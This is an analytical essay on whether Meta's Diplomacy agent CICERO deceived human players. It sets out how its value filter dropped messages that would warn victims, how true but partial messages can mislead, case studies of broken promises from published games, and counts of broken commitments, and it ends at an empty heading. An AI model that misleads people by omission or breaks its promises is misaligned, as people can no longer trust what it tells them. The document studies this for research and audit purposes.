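A Diplomacy expert reviewed five games that CICERO played against itself. Most of the rejected messages were poor or what the expert called "generic waffle" rather than clear contradictions, and the conversations were better without them. This partly offset any tendency of the nonsense filter to favour bland messages. The expert found no case in which a rejected inconsistent message would have helped CICERO. That fits the team's belief that honesty did CICERO little harm, but a well-timed lie may not work as well on copies of CICERO as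 it does on people.

### What the correspondence filter could not catch

The check covered only CICERO's own orders for the current turn. It could catch a false promise about a later turn only if the promise happened to change the model's prediction of CICERO's current orders.

Messages about alliances raise the same problem. A message like "We should work together until the end" might fail the check if CICERO was about to attack, because it might make the attack look less likely. The same message would pass if the attack was two turns away, because CICERO's current orders were still compatible with an alliance.

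The filter also left most statements about other players unchecked. CICERO could tell France that Germany was preparing to attack Burgundy, regardless of what Germany had told CICERO. That claim might not make CICERO's own orders look less likely, and the filter didn't compare it with Germany's messages or the planner's prediction for Germany. The filter didn't check the part of the intent that contained the recipient's orders either, so it would not have caught CICERO objecting to a move by Italy that CICERO itself had proposed.

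The correspondence filter checked even a promise about the current turn only when CICERO sent it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives an example in which Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark instead to defend against France. Germany doesn't tell England, which may already have ordered a unit to support the move to Sweden. If CICERO had been playing Germany and had meant the promise at first, the filter would have let the message through and would not have checked it again when the plan changed.

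## Filtering for advantage, and misleading by silence

When CICERO is about to attack, the correspondence filter allows the message "I'm attacking you this turn" because it matches CICERO's plan. Meta added the value filter to block messages like this, which help the victim prepare. The value filter scores a message by how much CICERO gains from the recipient's reaction, so it is the hardest part of the system to reconcile with the claim that CICERO was largely honest.

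### Information leakage

When CICERO writes a message based on its real plan, it can reveal to players which of their territories it is about to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues call this problem information leakage. Brown and colleagues compare it to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where it would be foolish to reveal that you are about to play rock.

The comparison with Rock-Paper-Scissors fits only part of Diplomacy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so neither expects the other to share anything useful. Diplomacy players do expect useful information, because allies need to know each other's moves. A player who receives a friendly message about some of CICERO's orders may therefore assume that the other orders are friendly too.

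Noam Brown told Popular Science that CICERO might also give an ally only the details the ally needed, since revealing more could leave CICERO open to betrayal. The intent couldn't control which orders a message mentioned, so Meta had CICERO generate several messages and discard those likely to hurt its own position most.

### How the value filter scores a draft

The filter compares eight drafts to the same player. For each one, CICERO adds the draft to the conversation as if it had already sent it, and updates the anchor policy, its prediction of what people would do next. It then runs piKL, the planning method that balances human habits against expected score, to predict how the recipient would play. The draft's value is CICERO's expected score if it carries out its plan against that predicted play. Leaving the other five players aside, this is:

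$$V(m) = \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid x, m)\, u(a, b)$$

Here *m* is the draft, *x* is the board and the conversation so far, and *b* is an action the recipient might play. *π* is the predicted probability of *b*, *a* is CICERO's planned action, and *u* is CICERO's expected score if it plays *a* and the recipient plays *b*.

CICERO's action is the same for all eight drafts, so the filter compares only ways of talking about a plan the planner has already chosen. The recipient doesn't know what CICERO will do, so their predicted moves depend on the message but not directly on the plan.

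Brown and colleagues wanted messages to count only through their effect on what the recipient believes and does. A single model trained to predict the final score directly from a message could confuse language that causes success with language that merely accompanies it. For example, players who are winning may write more confidently, but that may not be why they win. Running piKL also keeps the filter from overrating unrealistic messages. If a draft asks the recipient to make an obviously bad move, piKL predicts that the recipient will probably refuse, so the draft gets little credit.

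The filter acts only if the highest and lowest values differ by at least 0.007, or if the highest is at least 1.1 times the lowest. An average player's expected score is 0.143, so 0.007 is about a twentieth of that. The 1.1 rule matters only when CICERO is doing badly, with a lowest value under 0.07. If the lowest value is 0.03, a gap of 0.003 is enough.

Meta set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When it does, CICERO drops the three drafts with the lowest values and picks one of the other five at random. Brown and colleagues chose this rule to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. It is milder than Meta's announcement suggests in saying that filtering helps to "maximize value", which would mean always sending the best draft. The filter discards about 6% of the drafts it scores, far fewer than the nonsense filter does.

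### Eight drafts to England

Suppose CICERO plays France and plans to send its fleet from Brest into the English Channel and its army from Paris to Burgundy. England asks what France plans to do. CICERO's expected score is 0.200 if England leaves the Channel open and 0.160 if England guards it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Draft | Chance that England guards the Channel | CICERO's expected score | Value filter |
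|---|---|---|---|
| "My fleet is staying in Brest" | 10% | 0.196 | Keeps |
| "Are you still going for Norway?" | 15% | 0.194 | Keeps |
| "My army is going to Burgundy" | 20% | 0.192 | Keeps |
| "Good luck in the north" | 25% | 0.190 | Keeps |
| "Have you heard from Germany?" | 30% | 0.188 | Keeps |
| "I haven't decided about the fleet" | 50% | 0.180 | Drops |
| "I may need the Channel soon" | 75% | 0.170 | Drops |
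| "My fleet is entering the Channel" | 90% | 0.164 | Drops |

The best and worst drafts' scores differ by 0.032, which is enough for the filter to act. Two of the three drafts it drops would have warned England. The third, in which CICERO says it is undecided, is untrue, but the filter drops it because it would worry England enough to lower CICERO's score.

The draft with the highest value is a lie. The value filter would keep it, so CICERO relies on the correspondence filter to reject it, though that filter misses some contradictions. If the correspondence filter catches this lie, the four remaining drafts contain nothing false but don't mention the fleet.

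The value filter can't hide an attack that most of the drafts reveal. If five of the eight drafts mention the fleet's real destination, at least two of those pass the filter, and CICERO has at least a 40% chance of sending one of them.

### What the experts preferred

To test the filter, Meta took 127 situations where the filter would have acted and asked Diplomacy experts to compare messages it had kept with messages it had dropped. When the experts preferred one of the two, they chose the kept message 62% of the time (p < 0.05).

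The filter therefore did only slightly better than chance. Even if the experts had a preference in all 127 situations, they favoured the kept message in about 79 and the dropped one in about 48.

The result also doesn't show how often the filter concealed an attack. An expert might prefer a message because it hides a hostile plan, proposes a better move, or coordinates more clearly with an ally, and Brown and colleagues don't separate these reasons.

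### What can pass both filters

Brown and colleagues say that the correspondence filter favours messages that strengthen the other player's belief that CICERO will do what it plans. The value filter favours messages that lead the other player to act in ways that help CICERO. When CICERO writes to an ally, both filters usually favour the same messages. For example, if it plans to support England into Belgium, saying so makes the plan more believable and more likely to work.

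The aims conflict when CICERO is about to attack the player it is messaging, because the attack works best as a surprise. But the correspondence filter only rejects messages that make the plan noticeably less believable, so a vague, friendly message can pass both filters.

A partial truth can score even better on the correspondence filter. Suppose that, before CICERO replies to England, the prediction model gives its army a 50% chance of moving to Burgundy and its fleet a 20% chance of entering the Channel. If the two moves are independent, the probability of both is 10%. A message about Burgundy raises the army's figure to 95% and lowers the fleet's to 15%, so the probability of both rises to about 14%. The message makes the attack in the Channel look less likely, but it still scores well because the filter checks all of CICERO's orders together.

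Neither filter checks whether the recipient ends up with a true belief. Once several turns of friendly conversation have convinced England that France won't attack, another friendly message changes little, so it passes the correspondence filter. The value filter doesn't test for truth, so it would favour a message that corrects a false belief only if the correction helped CICERO.

### When CICERO stayed silent

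CICERO could also leave a player uninformed by sending no message. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that this happened when the filters rejected every draft. The value filter couldn't reject every draft on its own, because it always kept five of the eight, but the other filters could.

The message scheduler didn't receive the plan, so it couldn't withhold messages to hide a planned attack. However, Meta's additional rules indirectly linked plans to silence. During the first two game years, CICERO tried to write to every player each turn. After that, the only remaining rule was to write to players it planned to cooperate with, and this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

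Meta had no similar rule for players CICERO planned to attack. Hearing nothing from CICERO later in the game was therefore a slight warning sign, but only to someone who knew these rules.

### The case for calling it discretion

Andrew Goff's account in Vice supports the more favourable interpretation. According to Goff, CICERO usually gave honest answers to specific questions, and the information it didn't volunteer could be "good, bad, or indifferent". If it was as quiet about harmless plans as about hostile ones, it wasn't staying silent specifically to hide attacks.

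Some details of CICERO's design fit this account. It replied to a message unless the scheduler gave at least a 75% probability that no further message was needed, so it probably didn't often ignore direct questions. Most of its draft replies to such a question would probably address it, and the value filter could remove at most three drafts.

Goff gave two reasons why announcing an attack to the victim did CICERO little harm. People who admit to an attack are more believable when they later promise not to attack. And victims can't safely use the details, because the announcement might be a bluff or a double bluff.

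The value filter could account for some of the second reason, because it predicts how people respond to such announcements. It couldn't account for the trust that honesty earns, because the value function doesn't take messages as input. A warning to England scores lower if it would lead England to defend itself this turn, but no higher if it would lead England to trust France more next year. If Goff is right, the filter underrated frank messages.

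Adam Lerer, another member of the team, described the same limitation in connection with lying. He said that CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt later cooperation, and that this was one reason the team "abandoned" deception. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes his comment and raises the question of whether Meta had first tried to build a deceptive agent, which the comment doesn't make clear.

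Goff gives no counts, which weakens the account. "Usually" leaves room for exceptions, and an evasive answer would matter most when a player asks about an attack that is already under way. Goff also says CICERO learned on its own not to volunteer information. It probably did learn some of this from human messages, but Meta also built a filter that made it less forthcoming.

### The case for calling it concealment

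*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* names the value filter as CICERO's deceptive mechanism. The paper proposes four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and puts CICERO at the second, "moderate risk". It gives CICERO that rating on all five of its scales, including how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. In this case, the harm was that recreational players lost games and misplaced their trust.

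The paper defines deception as intentionally influencing someone's decision so that they accept something false, while not acting as though that falsehood were true. True statements and omissions can both meet this definition. The paper finds that, by this standard, CICERO deceived people about its intentions and about whether it was human.

The filter acted only when CICERO's draft messages differed enough in value, and even then it dropped just three, so some messages disclosing hostile plans could get through. That makes it less thorough than its description, in which it rejected messages that would disclose such plans.

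But the paper's claim that deception was neither a goal nor an expected outcome is too generous. Meta may not have wanted CICERO to make false statements, but Bakhtin and colleagues foresaw that it might reveal its attacks and built a filter to reduce the risk. The filter also meets the condition about intention better than any other part of CICERO, because it selects messages by their predicted effect on the recipient's actions.

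The condition that someone accepted something false is harder to establish. The paper infers it from CICERO's design and its game results, but Meta didn't ask players what they believed during the league games.

A comment by the writer Gwern, also quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, helps explain how people can examine the same system and disagree. Gwern argues that honesty is a property of the whole system, so honest parts can still deceive when combined. In the example with England, the dialogue model writes some truthful drafts, the correspondence filter removes the lie, and the value filter removes the warnings. Each step has a reasonable purpose, but England still gets a friendly message with no hint about the fleet.

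### Evidence that would settle the question

A discreet agent keeps its plans private without making the listener more confident in something false. To tell whether CICERO was discreet or misleading, researchers would need to know what its victims expected before and after each message. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that this is hard to measure and leaves the broader kind of deception for later work.

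*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) offers a way to set up the measurement. It represents the world as a list of facts, each true or false. A speaker can state that a fact is true, state that it is false, or omit it, and the listener then updates their beliefs. CICERO tells England about the move to Burgundy but omits the move to the Channel. If England's estimate of the chance of an attack stays at 20%, CICERO has only kept a secret. If the estimate falls to 15%, CICERO has misled England, although everything it said was true.

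Researchers could test this by asking players, before and after each message, how likely they think CICERO is to attack them that turn. Running some games without the value filter would show how much of any effect comes from the filter. A simpler test would use CICERO's own models, which Meta has released, to predict how a victim would play after CICERO's message and how the same victim would play without it. If victims regularly defend less after the message, CICERO was doing more than keeping quiet. This test would depend on how well the models predict people.

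Comparing what CICERO writes under different plans would also help. If it sends the same message whether or not it is about to attack, the message contains no information about whether it will. In Meta's published example, England's question to Russia about Norway was such a message.

On No Priors, Brown recalled CICERO telling a nervous neighbour that it was completely certain not to attack, which was true. CICERO may reassure players like this when it has no plan to attack and change the subject when it does. If so, a player who knows the pattern can treat a change of subject as a warning, but one who doesn't might still be misled.

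Recent work on other AI agents shows that researchers can tell discretion from misdirection in practice. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and completing a task conflicted. Of 135 agents that pushed for a particular task, 41 made false claims and 66 misdirected others without making a specific false claim. The other 28 showed no deception, mostly because they avoided factual statements and declined to explain their preference, even under pressure.

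By that standard, saying "I'd rather not say where my fleet is going" would be discreet, while replying instead that the army is moving to Burgundy could count as misdirection. The value filter would probably favour the second answer, because refusing to discuss the fleet would give England a reason to guard the Channel.

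## Reading the published games for broken promises

Meta tested CICERO's honesty on samples of messages that its own experts had labelled. Readers can check it independently by comparing what CICERO told each player in the league games with the orders it then played. Park, Goldstein and colleagues did this with Meta's game data and concluded that CICERO had learned to deceive people systematically. However, messages and orders alone often don't show which part of the system went wrong.

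### What the published games contain

Weights & Biases' *CICERO Meta AI's Open Source Model Plays Diplomacy Strategizes With Players* points readers to logs of CICERO's games in the project's public code repository. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that Meta asked the other players after the experiment for consent to publish their exchanges with CICERO, so some conversations may be missing from the logs. An auditor who finds no warning to England in a game should therefore check whether the log includes CICERO's conversation with England.

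CICERO's orders reveal more about its plans than a person's would, because they show its final intent in full. Its messages partly reveal its earlier intents, so a message to Germany can be evidence of what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England.

### Auditing one promise

An audit of a turn begins with a list of everything CICERO promised to do. Each entry needs the time of the message, the recipient, the unit involved and the turn when the promise is due. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) gives the example of Germany telling England, "I'll support your invasion of Sweden in the next turn." Because the promise is for the next turn, researchers would check that turn's orders to see whether Germany gave the support or made a contradictory move.

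That example comes from work in which researchers translated messages into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that turns a sentence into structured data. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* used the notation to separate talk about moves from general conversation, and the method allows comparisons across many games. For a single game, reading by hand is slower but works better for short replies. If England asks for support into Norway and CICERO answers "sure", the content of the promise is in England's message.

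The auditor then looks up the orders. A mismatch doesn't always mean that CICERO broke its word, because England may have released it from the promise in a later message or failed to do something the promise depended on. Support that CICERO ordered can also fail if England's unit went somewhere else.

The last step is to put all of CICERO's conversations on one timeline. In this invented example, CICERO plays Turkey and has a fleet in Ankara, next to the Black Sea.

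| Time | Recipient | Message | Order it implies for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | Russia | "I'll stay out of the Black Sea" | Anything but a move to the Black Sea |
| 1:50 | Austria | "I'm taking the Black Sea, can you hit Rumania?" | Move to the Black Sea |
| 3:10 | Russia | "Good luck against Germany" | None |
| 5:00 | (orders played) | | Moves to the Black Sea |

The conversation with Russia and the orders are enough to show that CICERO broke a commitment. The message to Austria places the change of plan sometime before 1:50, so CICERO had probably already decided to attack when it wrote to Russia again at 3:10 without correcting its promise.

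If CICERO had written to Austria first and Russia second, the same promise would look much worse, because CICERO would apparently have made it while planning the attack.

### From a broken promise to a cause

The timeline also helps an auditor judge which gap in CICERO's design let the promise fail.

| What the auditor finds | Gap that fits best |
|---|---|
| CICERO's messages fit the promise at first and a different plan later | Replanning |
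| The promise concerns an alliance, a condition or another player's moves | Content outside the intent |
| The promise falls due after the current turn | A promise for a later turn |
| CICERO makes incompatible arrangements with two players | Separate handling of recipients |
| CICERO already planned a contrary order when it made the promise | A false statement that the correspondence filter missed |

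More than one row can apply. Every answer is an inference because the auditor has the messages and the orders but not CICERO's plans in between.

Timing can help the auditor judge whether a broken promise came from a change of plan, but only to a limited extent. CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, so a message sent 20 seconds after a change of plan may still reflect the old plan. Over longer intervals, the auditor can look for an incoming message that might have caused the change, such as an offer from Germany. If there isn't one, replanning is less likely but still possible, since the planner's random sampling could switch it from one action to another of nearly equal value.

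### The cases in the paper

Park told Courthouse News that Meta's description of CICERO as largely honest had seemed "suspiciously rosy and overconfident" to him, because well-timed betrayal is such an advantage in Diplomacy. He and his colleagues went through Meta's data, released a preprint in 2023, and published the paper in the journal Patterns on 10 May 2024. They were looking for deception, so their examples can't show how often it happened.

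Three of their cases involve orders. A fourth, the invented girlfriend, doesn't.

| Case | Game identified | Sequence described | Contrary move described |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and the North Sea | 438141 | Plan with Germany, promise to England, report to Germany | CICERO said it was ready to attack |
| France and the demilitarised zone | 438141 | Agreement with England, proposal to Germany | CICERO proposed an attack |
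| Austria and Russia | No | Agreement, attack, explanation | CICERO attacked Russia |

Park and colleagues report an attack that broke the agreement only in the Austrian case. They credit that case to an earlier source, Belfield (2022), and give no number for the game. The two French cases are easier to trace because they come from a numbered game, 438141. For these, the paper gives selected messages, but its text doesn't list France's orders. A reader would need to get those orders from the game's log to complete the audit.

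### France, Germany and the North Sea

In game 438141, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, off England's east coast. It then promised to help England against anyone who entered that region. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had French support.

All orders in Diplomacy take effect at once, so France could not wait for an invasion and then respond, even though the promise sounds conditional. If England had a fleet in the North Sea, France could defend it only by ordering a nearby French fleet to support it in advance. The promise is therefore fairly easy to check. If France gave that order on the turn of the attack, CICERO kept its word to England and misled Germany. If France had a fleet in reach and gave it any other order, CICERO broke its promise to England.

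It is harder to establish what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England. The sequence of messages allows three possibilities.

| CICERO's plan when it made the promise | Status of the promise | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support the English fleet | Sincere, then dropped | CICERO replanned and didn't tell England |
| Attack, or leave the English fleet without support | False when sent | The message contradicted the plan and passed the correspondence filter |
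| No plan yet, because the promise was for a later turn | Neither meant nor contradicted | The promise fell outside what the planner had decided |

Which of these is more likely depends partly on whether all the messages were sent in one turn, which the paper's text doesn't say. If they were spread over several turns, CICERO would have made a new plan each turn, and its promise to England in the middle could easily have been sincere. If they were all sent within one five-minute turn, a sincere promise would have required CICERO to switch from attacking England to defending it and back.

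A single failure is enough to produce a false statement, and the correspondence filter let some contradictory messages through in Meta's own tests. If the messages all belong to one turn, such a failure is the simpler explanation.

CICERO's separate handling of each recipient is the gap that best fits the case, because it contributes to the problem under all three explanations. The intent behind a message to England contained French and English orders but no German ones, so it left out Germany's part in the invasion. Bakhtin and colleagues describe no check designed to compare a promise to one player with an arrangement CICERO had made with another. This is an inference from the system's design, and the message log can't confirm it.

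### Was it premeditated?

Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated deception. They write that CICERO planned to build a fake alliance so that England would leave itself undefended. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* goes a little further, saying that CICERO approached Germany "with a plan to trick England".

The sequence in the paper begins with CICERO and Germany agreeing to invade England, which shows hostility towards England but not a plan to deceive it. To support the claim that CICERO planned the deception, an auditor would want a message to Germany, sent before CICERO's promise to England, that proposed reassuring England.

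The planner chose only orders, and nothing in it represented a fake alliance as a step towards an attack, so it had no obvious way to form such a scheme.

The pattern could still have come from the dialogue model. People who conspire against a neighbour often reassure the neighbour and then report back to their partner, and the model learned to imitate what people write. Its input included the plot with Germany when it wrote to England, and England's trusting replies when it wrote to Germany. That would explain how CICERO could remark on England's false belief although no component had planned to create it.

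The value filter may have helped by dropping drafts that would have put England on guard. This filtering was the closest CICERO came to choosing words for their effect on a victim, but it worked on one message at a time.

Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped CICERO win the game. It finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. If these were supply centres, the scoring rule gave it more than four times the runner-up's points. The size of the win doesn't show how much the deception contributed, since CICERO was a strong player anyway. An auditor could estimate the contribution better by checking how many centres CICERO took from England after the promise, and whether England had moved units away in the meantime.

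### The demilitarised zone

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both would keep free of units. Soon afterwards it proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues class this as betrayal but don't argue that CICERO was insincere from the start.

Here the promise came before the hostile proposal, which fits Meta's account of a change of mind well. CICERO could have planned to respect the zone, then recomputed its plan after another message and calculated that attacking England was more valuable. This replanning is the most likely explanation for the broken promise. The promise probably also covered later turns, since players usually expect such a zone to last.

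The proposal to Germany did not itself break a commitment. Germany could have refused, or France and Germany could have attacked England somewhere else while France kept out of the zone. England would have had good reason to feel betrayed by such an attack too, but CICERO would have kept the literal agreement. The auditor needs to know which regions the agreement covered and how long it was meant to last, and then check every French order that could have broken it.

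The auditor should also check what CICERO wrote to England after approaching Germany. Silence would be consistent with the message scheduler having no information about the plan. If CICERO assured England again that the zone still held, that would be more serious, and the case would resemble the one in the North Sea.

Both cases involve France, England and Germany in the same game, and the paper's text doesn't give their order. If CICERO agreed to the zone before the exchange about the North Sea, the two may be stages of a single betrayal. Anyone counting broken promises would need to establish the order before treating them as separate incidents.

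### Austria's explanation to Russia

In the third case, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. When that player asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria.

A non-aggression agreement is a promise about future turns, so this gap is the most likely explanation. An agreement from several turns earlier might not have fit into the anchor policy's input. If Austria made the agreement and attacked in the same turn, replanning would be a better explanation. The short exchange in the paper doesn't show which happened.

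This answer describes a pre-emptive attack on a partner that Austria had stopped trusting. Park and colleagues write that CICERO "explained its deception" with it, but the answer contains no admission of deception. A person who gave that reason truthfully would have broken the agreement without having lied when making it.

The answer is also weak evidence of why CICERO attacked. The planner predicted Russia's moves for the current turn, and a likely Russian attack could have made striking first more valuable. But the dialogue model didn't receive the planner's reasons, and fear of being attacked is a natural excuse for anyone who has just attacked an ally.

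The correspondence filter couldn't have tested the answer, because the answer was a claim about the past. Since it contains no promise, it belongs in a separate list of factual claims in an audit.

### A change of mind, or a lie?

Meta's team gave its general answer before Park and colleagues published their cases. MetaAI_Official wrote in the December 2022 Reddit session, *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO*, that CICERO may change its mind about its moves but doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Goff added that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them", and that it then genuinely changed its plan. Mike Lewis had made a similar claim on Twitter, writing that Meta had designed CICERO to "never intentionally backstab".

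Lewis's tweet went on to say that CICERO sometimes changes its mind. The Conversation quotes the part about backstabbing without that qualification, which makes Meta's claim sound stronger than it was. Before critics found broken promises, Meta AI (2022) had already said in its launch post that CICERO based its conversations on plans that it "develops and revises over time".

Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because CICERO, playing France, allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray England. This order rules out the simplest defence, that CICERO sincerely promised to protect England and then got a better offer from Germany. But CICERO recomputed its intent whenever it sent or received a message, so it could have planned the attack, switched to defending England when England wrote, and switched back when it next talked to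 Germany. A change of mind therefore can't be ruled out, although two well-timed reversals are less likely than one.

A later LessWrong essay that compared CICERO to a prospective flatmate grants that Meta could technically be right about every individual message. But it calls Meta's specification porous and argues that an intention that flips every few seconds hardly counts as an intention. On this view, CICERO would still have deceived England.

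For England, the essay's standard is more useful, because a promise that is sincere only until the next message gives an ally almost nothing to rely on. Knowing whether CICERO meant its promise still helps locate the fault. A message that was false when sent points to the dialogue model and the correspondence filter, while a sincere promise that CICERO later dropped points to the planner and the lack of any correction.

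Park's general explanation of AI deception doesn't fit CICERO well. He told Courthouse News that deception arises because it turns out to be the best way to perform well at a system's training task. But CICERO's dialogue model was trained to predict human messages and earned no reward for winning, and the self-play that trained the value function contained no messages. CICERO's training therefore never rewarded a successful lie, though CICERO could still pick up deceptive phrases from people and benefit from a neighbour's trust.

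Meta said little in public about the individual cases. When the Patterns paper came out, the company sent a statement to the news agency AFP. According to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions. It described CICERO as "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. Meta neither defended nor withdrew its earlier claim that CICERO didn't lie intentionally.

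### The record that would settle it

A log of CICERO's intent when it wrote each message would resolve most of this dispute. For the North Sea, the relevant part is the orders for France in the intent behind the promise to England. If they included support for England's fleet, CICERO meant the promise in the only sense that Meta's design allows. If they included the attack, the promise was a lie by the same standard. If no order bore on the promise, CICERO had promised something its plan didn't cover.

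Goff said "you could see" that CICERO meant its messages, which suggests that the team could look at these intents, at least in some games. It is unconfirmed whether Meta released them. The paper's data statement and Bakhtin and colleagues' description of the data deposit, a single 52.7 MB archive, both list the code and the data behind the figures and tables. Neither mentions intents logged for each message.

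Without that log, researchers could try to reconstruct the intents with CICERO's released models. They would give the planner the board and conversations from just before the promise to England and run it many times, because its sampling is random. If 30 of 50 runs produced an order to support the English fleet, it would be quite plausible that the promise was sincere. If none did, Meta's explanation would be hard to defend for that message.

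The reconstruction would work best for a game where every player had agreed to publication. If Germany's messages were missing, for example, the planner would predict Germany's moves without taking the agreement to invade into account, and might choose to defend England for that reason alone.

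## Counting broken commitments

The cases that Park and colleagues collected show that CICERO sometimes broke its word, but not how often. Estimating a rate requires comparing every message in a set of games with the orders that followed, including the thousands of messages that broke no commitment. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and eight co-authors did this for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and found that CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did, although people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

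### Twenty-four games with a known bot

The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. Across all the games, humans filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league, and games typically ended after 14 turns of movement.

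Unlike Meta, the researchers told players in advance that a bot would take part, and asked them to guess which countries it was playing. The guesses improved during the game, with the average F-score rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The F-score penalises both missed bots and false accusations, and has a maximum of 1.

Players marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It also wrote most of the 27,665 messages, about 205 per CICERO seat compared with 107 per human seat.

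### From a sentence to a broken commitment

The researchers trained a parser, a model that translates messages into Abstract Meaning Representation, so that a program could extract the promised orders. Suppose England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees. The parser should produce the order for that move and record it as Germany's commitment, because agreeing to a proposal counts the same as making the promise directly. The program then looks for the order among those Germany submitted at the end of the turn:

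$$\mathrm{BC}(a, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \notin A \\ 0 & \text{if } a \in A \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the order the sender promised the recipient, and *A* is the set of the sender's final orders. If Germany's fleet goes to Norway instead, the promised order is missing from *A* and the program counts one broken commitment, regardless of motive.

The idea comes from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), which studied artificial agents that agree on contracts about their moves. Promises are harder to identify when players write in ordinary English. Annotators found information about moves in 4,466 human utterances, but it was complete in only 598. The rest left something out, often a detail that was obvious from the map.

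The program found these broken commitments:

| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | Human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO | CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Human | CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

CICERO broke commitments to people at about half the rate that people broke commitments to each other. If every message were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. But the messages come from only 24 games, and one treacherous player can account for several broken commitments, so the evidence is weaker than the number of messages suggests.

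### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To test the program, experts judged a sample of 4,792 messages for themselves.

| | Program found a broken commitment | Program found none |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found deception | 20 | 8 |
| Experts found none | 19 | 4,745 |

Of the program's 39 detections, 20 were correct, a precision of 0.51. It found 20 of the 28 real cases, a recall of 0.71. The parser caused some of the false alarms. In one game, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another unit forced it out, but the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia.

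These figures allow a rough correction of the 53 detections:

$$53 \times \frac{0.51}{0.71} \approx 38$$

Multiplying by the precision removes the false alarms and leaves about 27 real cases. Since the program finds only 71% of real cases, dividing by 0.71 adds those it missed, giving about 38 broken commitments, or 0.55% of CICERO's messages to people.

The correction assumes that the program was as accurate on CICERO's messages as on the whole sample, which included messages from both CICERO and people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* doesn't report separate error rates for the two. The parser learned from human messages, so it may have handled CICERO's differently.

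The program's precision also falls when broken commitments are rarer, so if CICERO broke fewer than people did, false alarms would make up a larger share of its detections. The program raised a false alarm on 0.4% of the messages that experts considered honest. At that rate, about 28 of CICERO's 53 detections would be false, and the corrected total would be about 35. The same method gives about 36 broken commitments between people, or 1.6% of their messages, so CICERO's rate would be a third of theirs instead of half.

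The two estimates for CICERO are close, but both are based on a small number of errors in the test sample. With sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from the high twenties to the low fifties.

### Why people suspected CICERO more

People marked 1,005 (14.4%) of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, compared with 162 (7.1%) of those they received from other people. The CICERO messages marked as lies outnumber its detected broken commitments by 19 to 1.

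Most of these suspicions were probably wrong, at least about promised moves. Experts checked 1,868 messages that people had received in four of the games. The recipients had marked 289 as lies, and the experts agreed with five of those labels. The experts also found seven deceptive messages that the recipients had believed.

One possible reason people suspected CICERO more often is that they knew a bot was present and became better at recognising it, so they may have distrusted its messages because a bot sent them. The researchers ran no games in which players were unaware of the bot, so they couldn't measure this effect.

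CICERO's writing may also have been to blame. Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, told USC Viterbi that CICERO repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." If May meant that CICERO regularly announced one move and played another, his comment is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken commitments. It makes more sense if he meant messages about alliances, reasons or past events, which the program couldn't check. Players had no neutral label for messages they received, so they may have marked a confused message as a lie because it clearly wasn't true.

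People may also have noticed real deception that the program missed, or distrusted CICERO because it was winning. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, language models playing the game generally took a less friendly view of a player as that player's forces grew, and people may do the same.

The researchers also surveyed the players and received 42 responses to the questions about transparency. About 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed about the AI players. This confirms that CICERO made a worse impression, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

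### Lies and broken commitments rarely coincide

People marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, and 45 of their messages to each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. A more informative comparison uses only the messages sent to each kind of recipient: people marked 5.3% of their messages to CICERO as lies, and 2.0% of their messages to each other. By their own account, people lied to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. Yet the program found slightly fewer broken commitments per message in what they wrote to CICERO.

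The two measures mostly identify different messages. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages sent by people and judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. So people also broke promises they had apparently meant when they made them, as Meta's team said CICERO did.

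The senders had marked another 72 of the 1,611 messages as lies, but the experts saw no deception in them. Some lies don't show up in a player's orders, so a count of broken commitments can't include them.

### What the count leaves out

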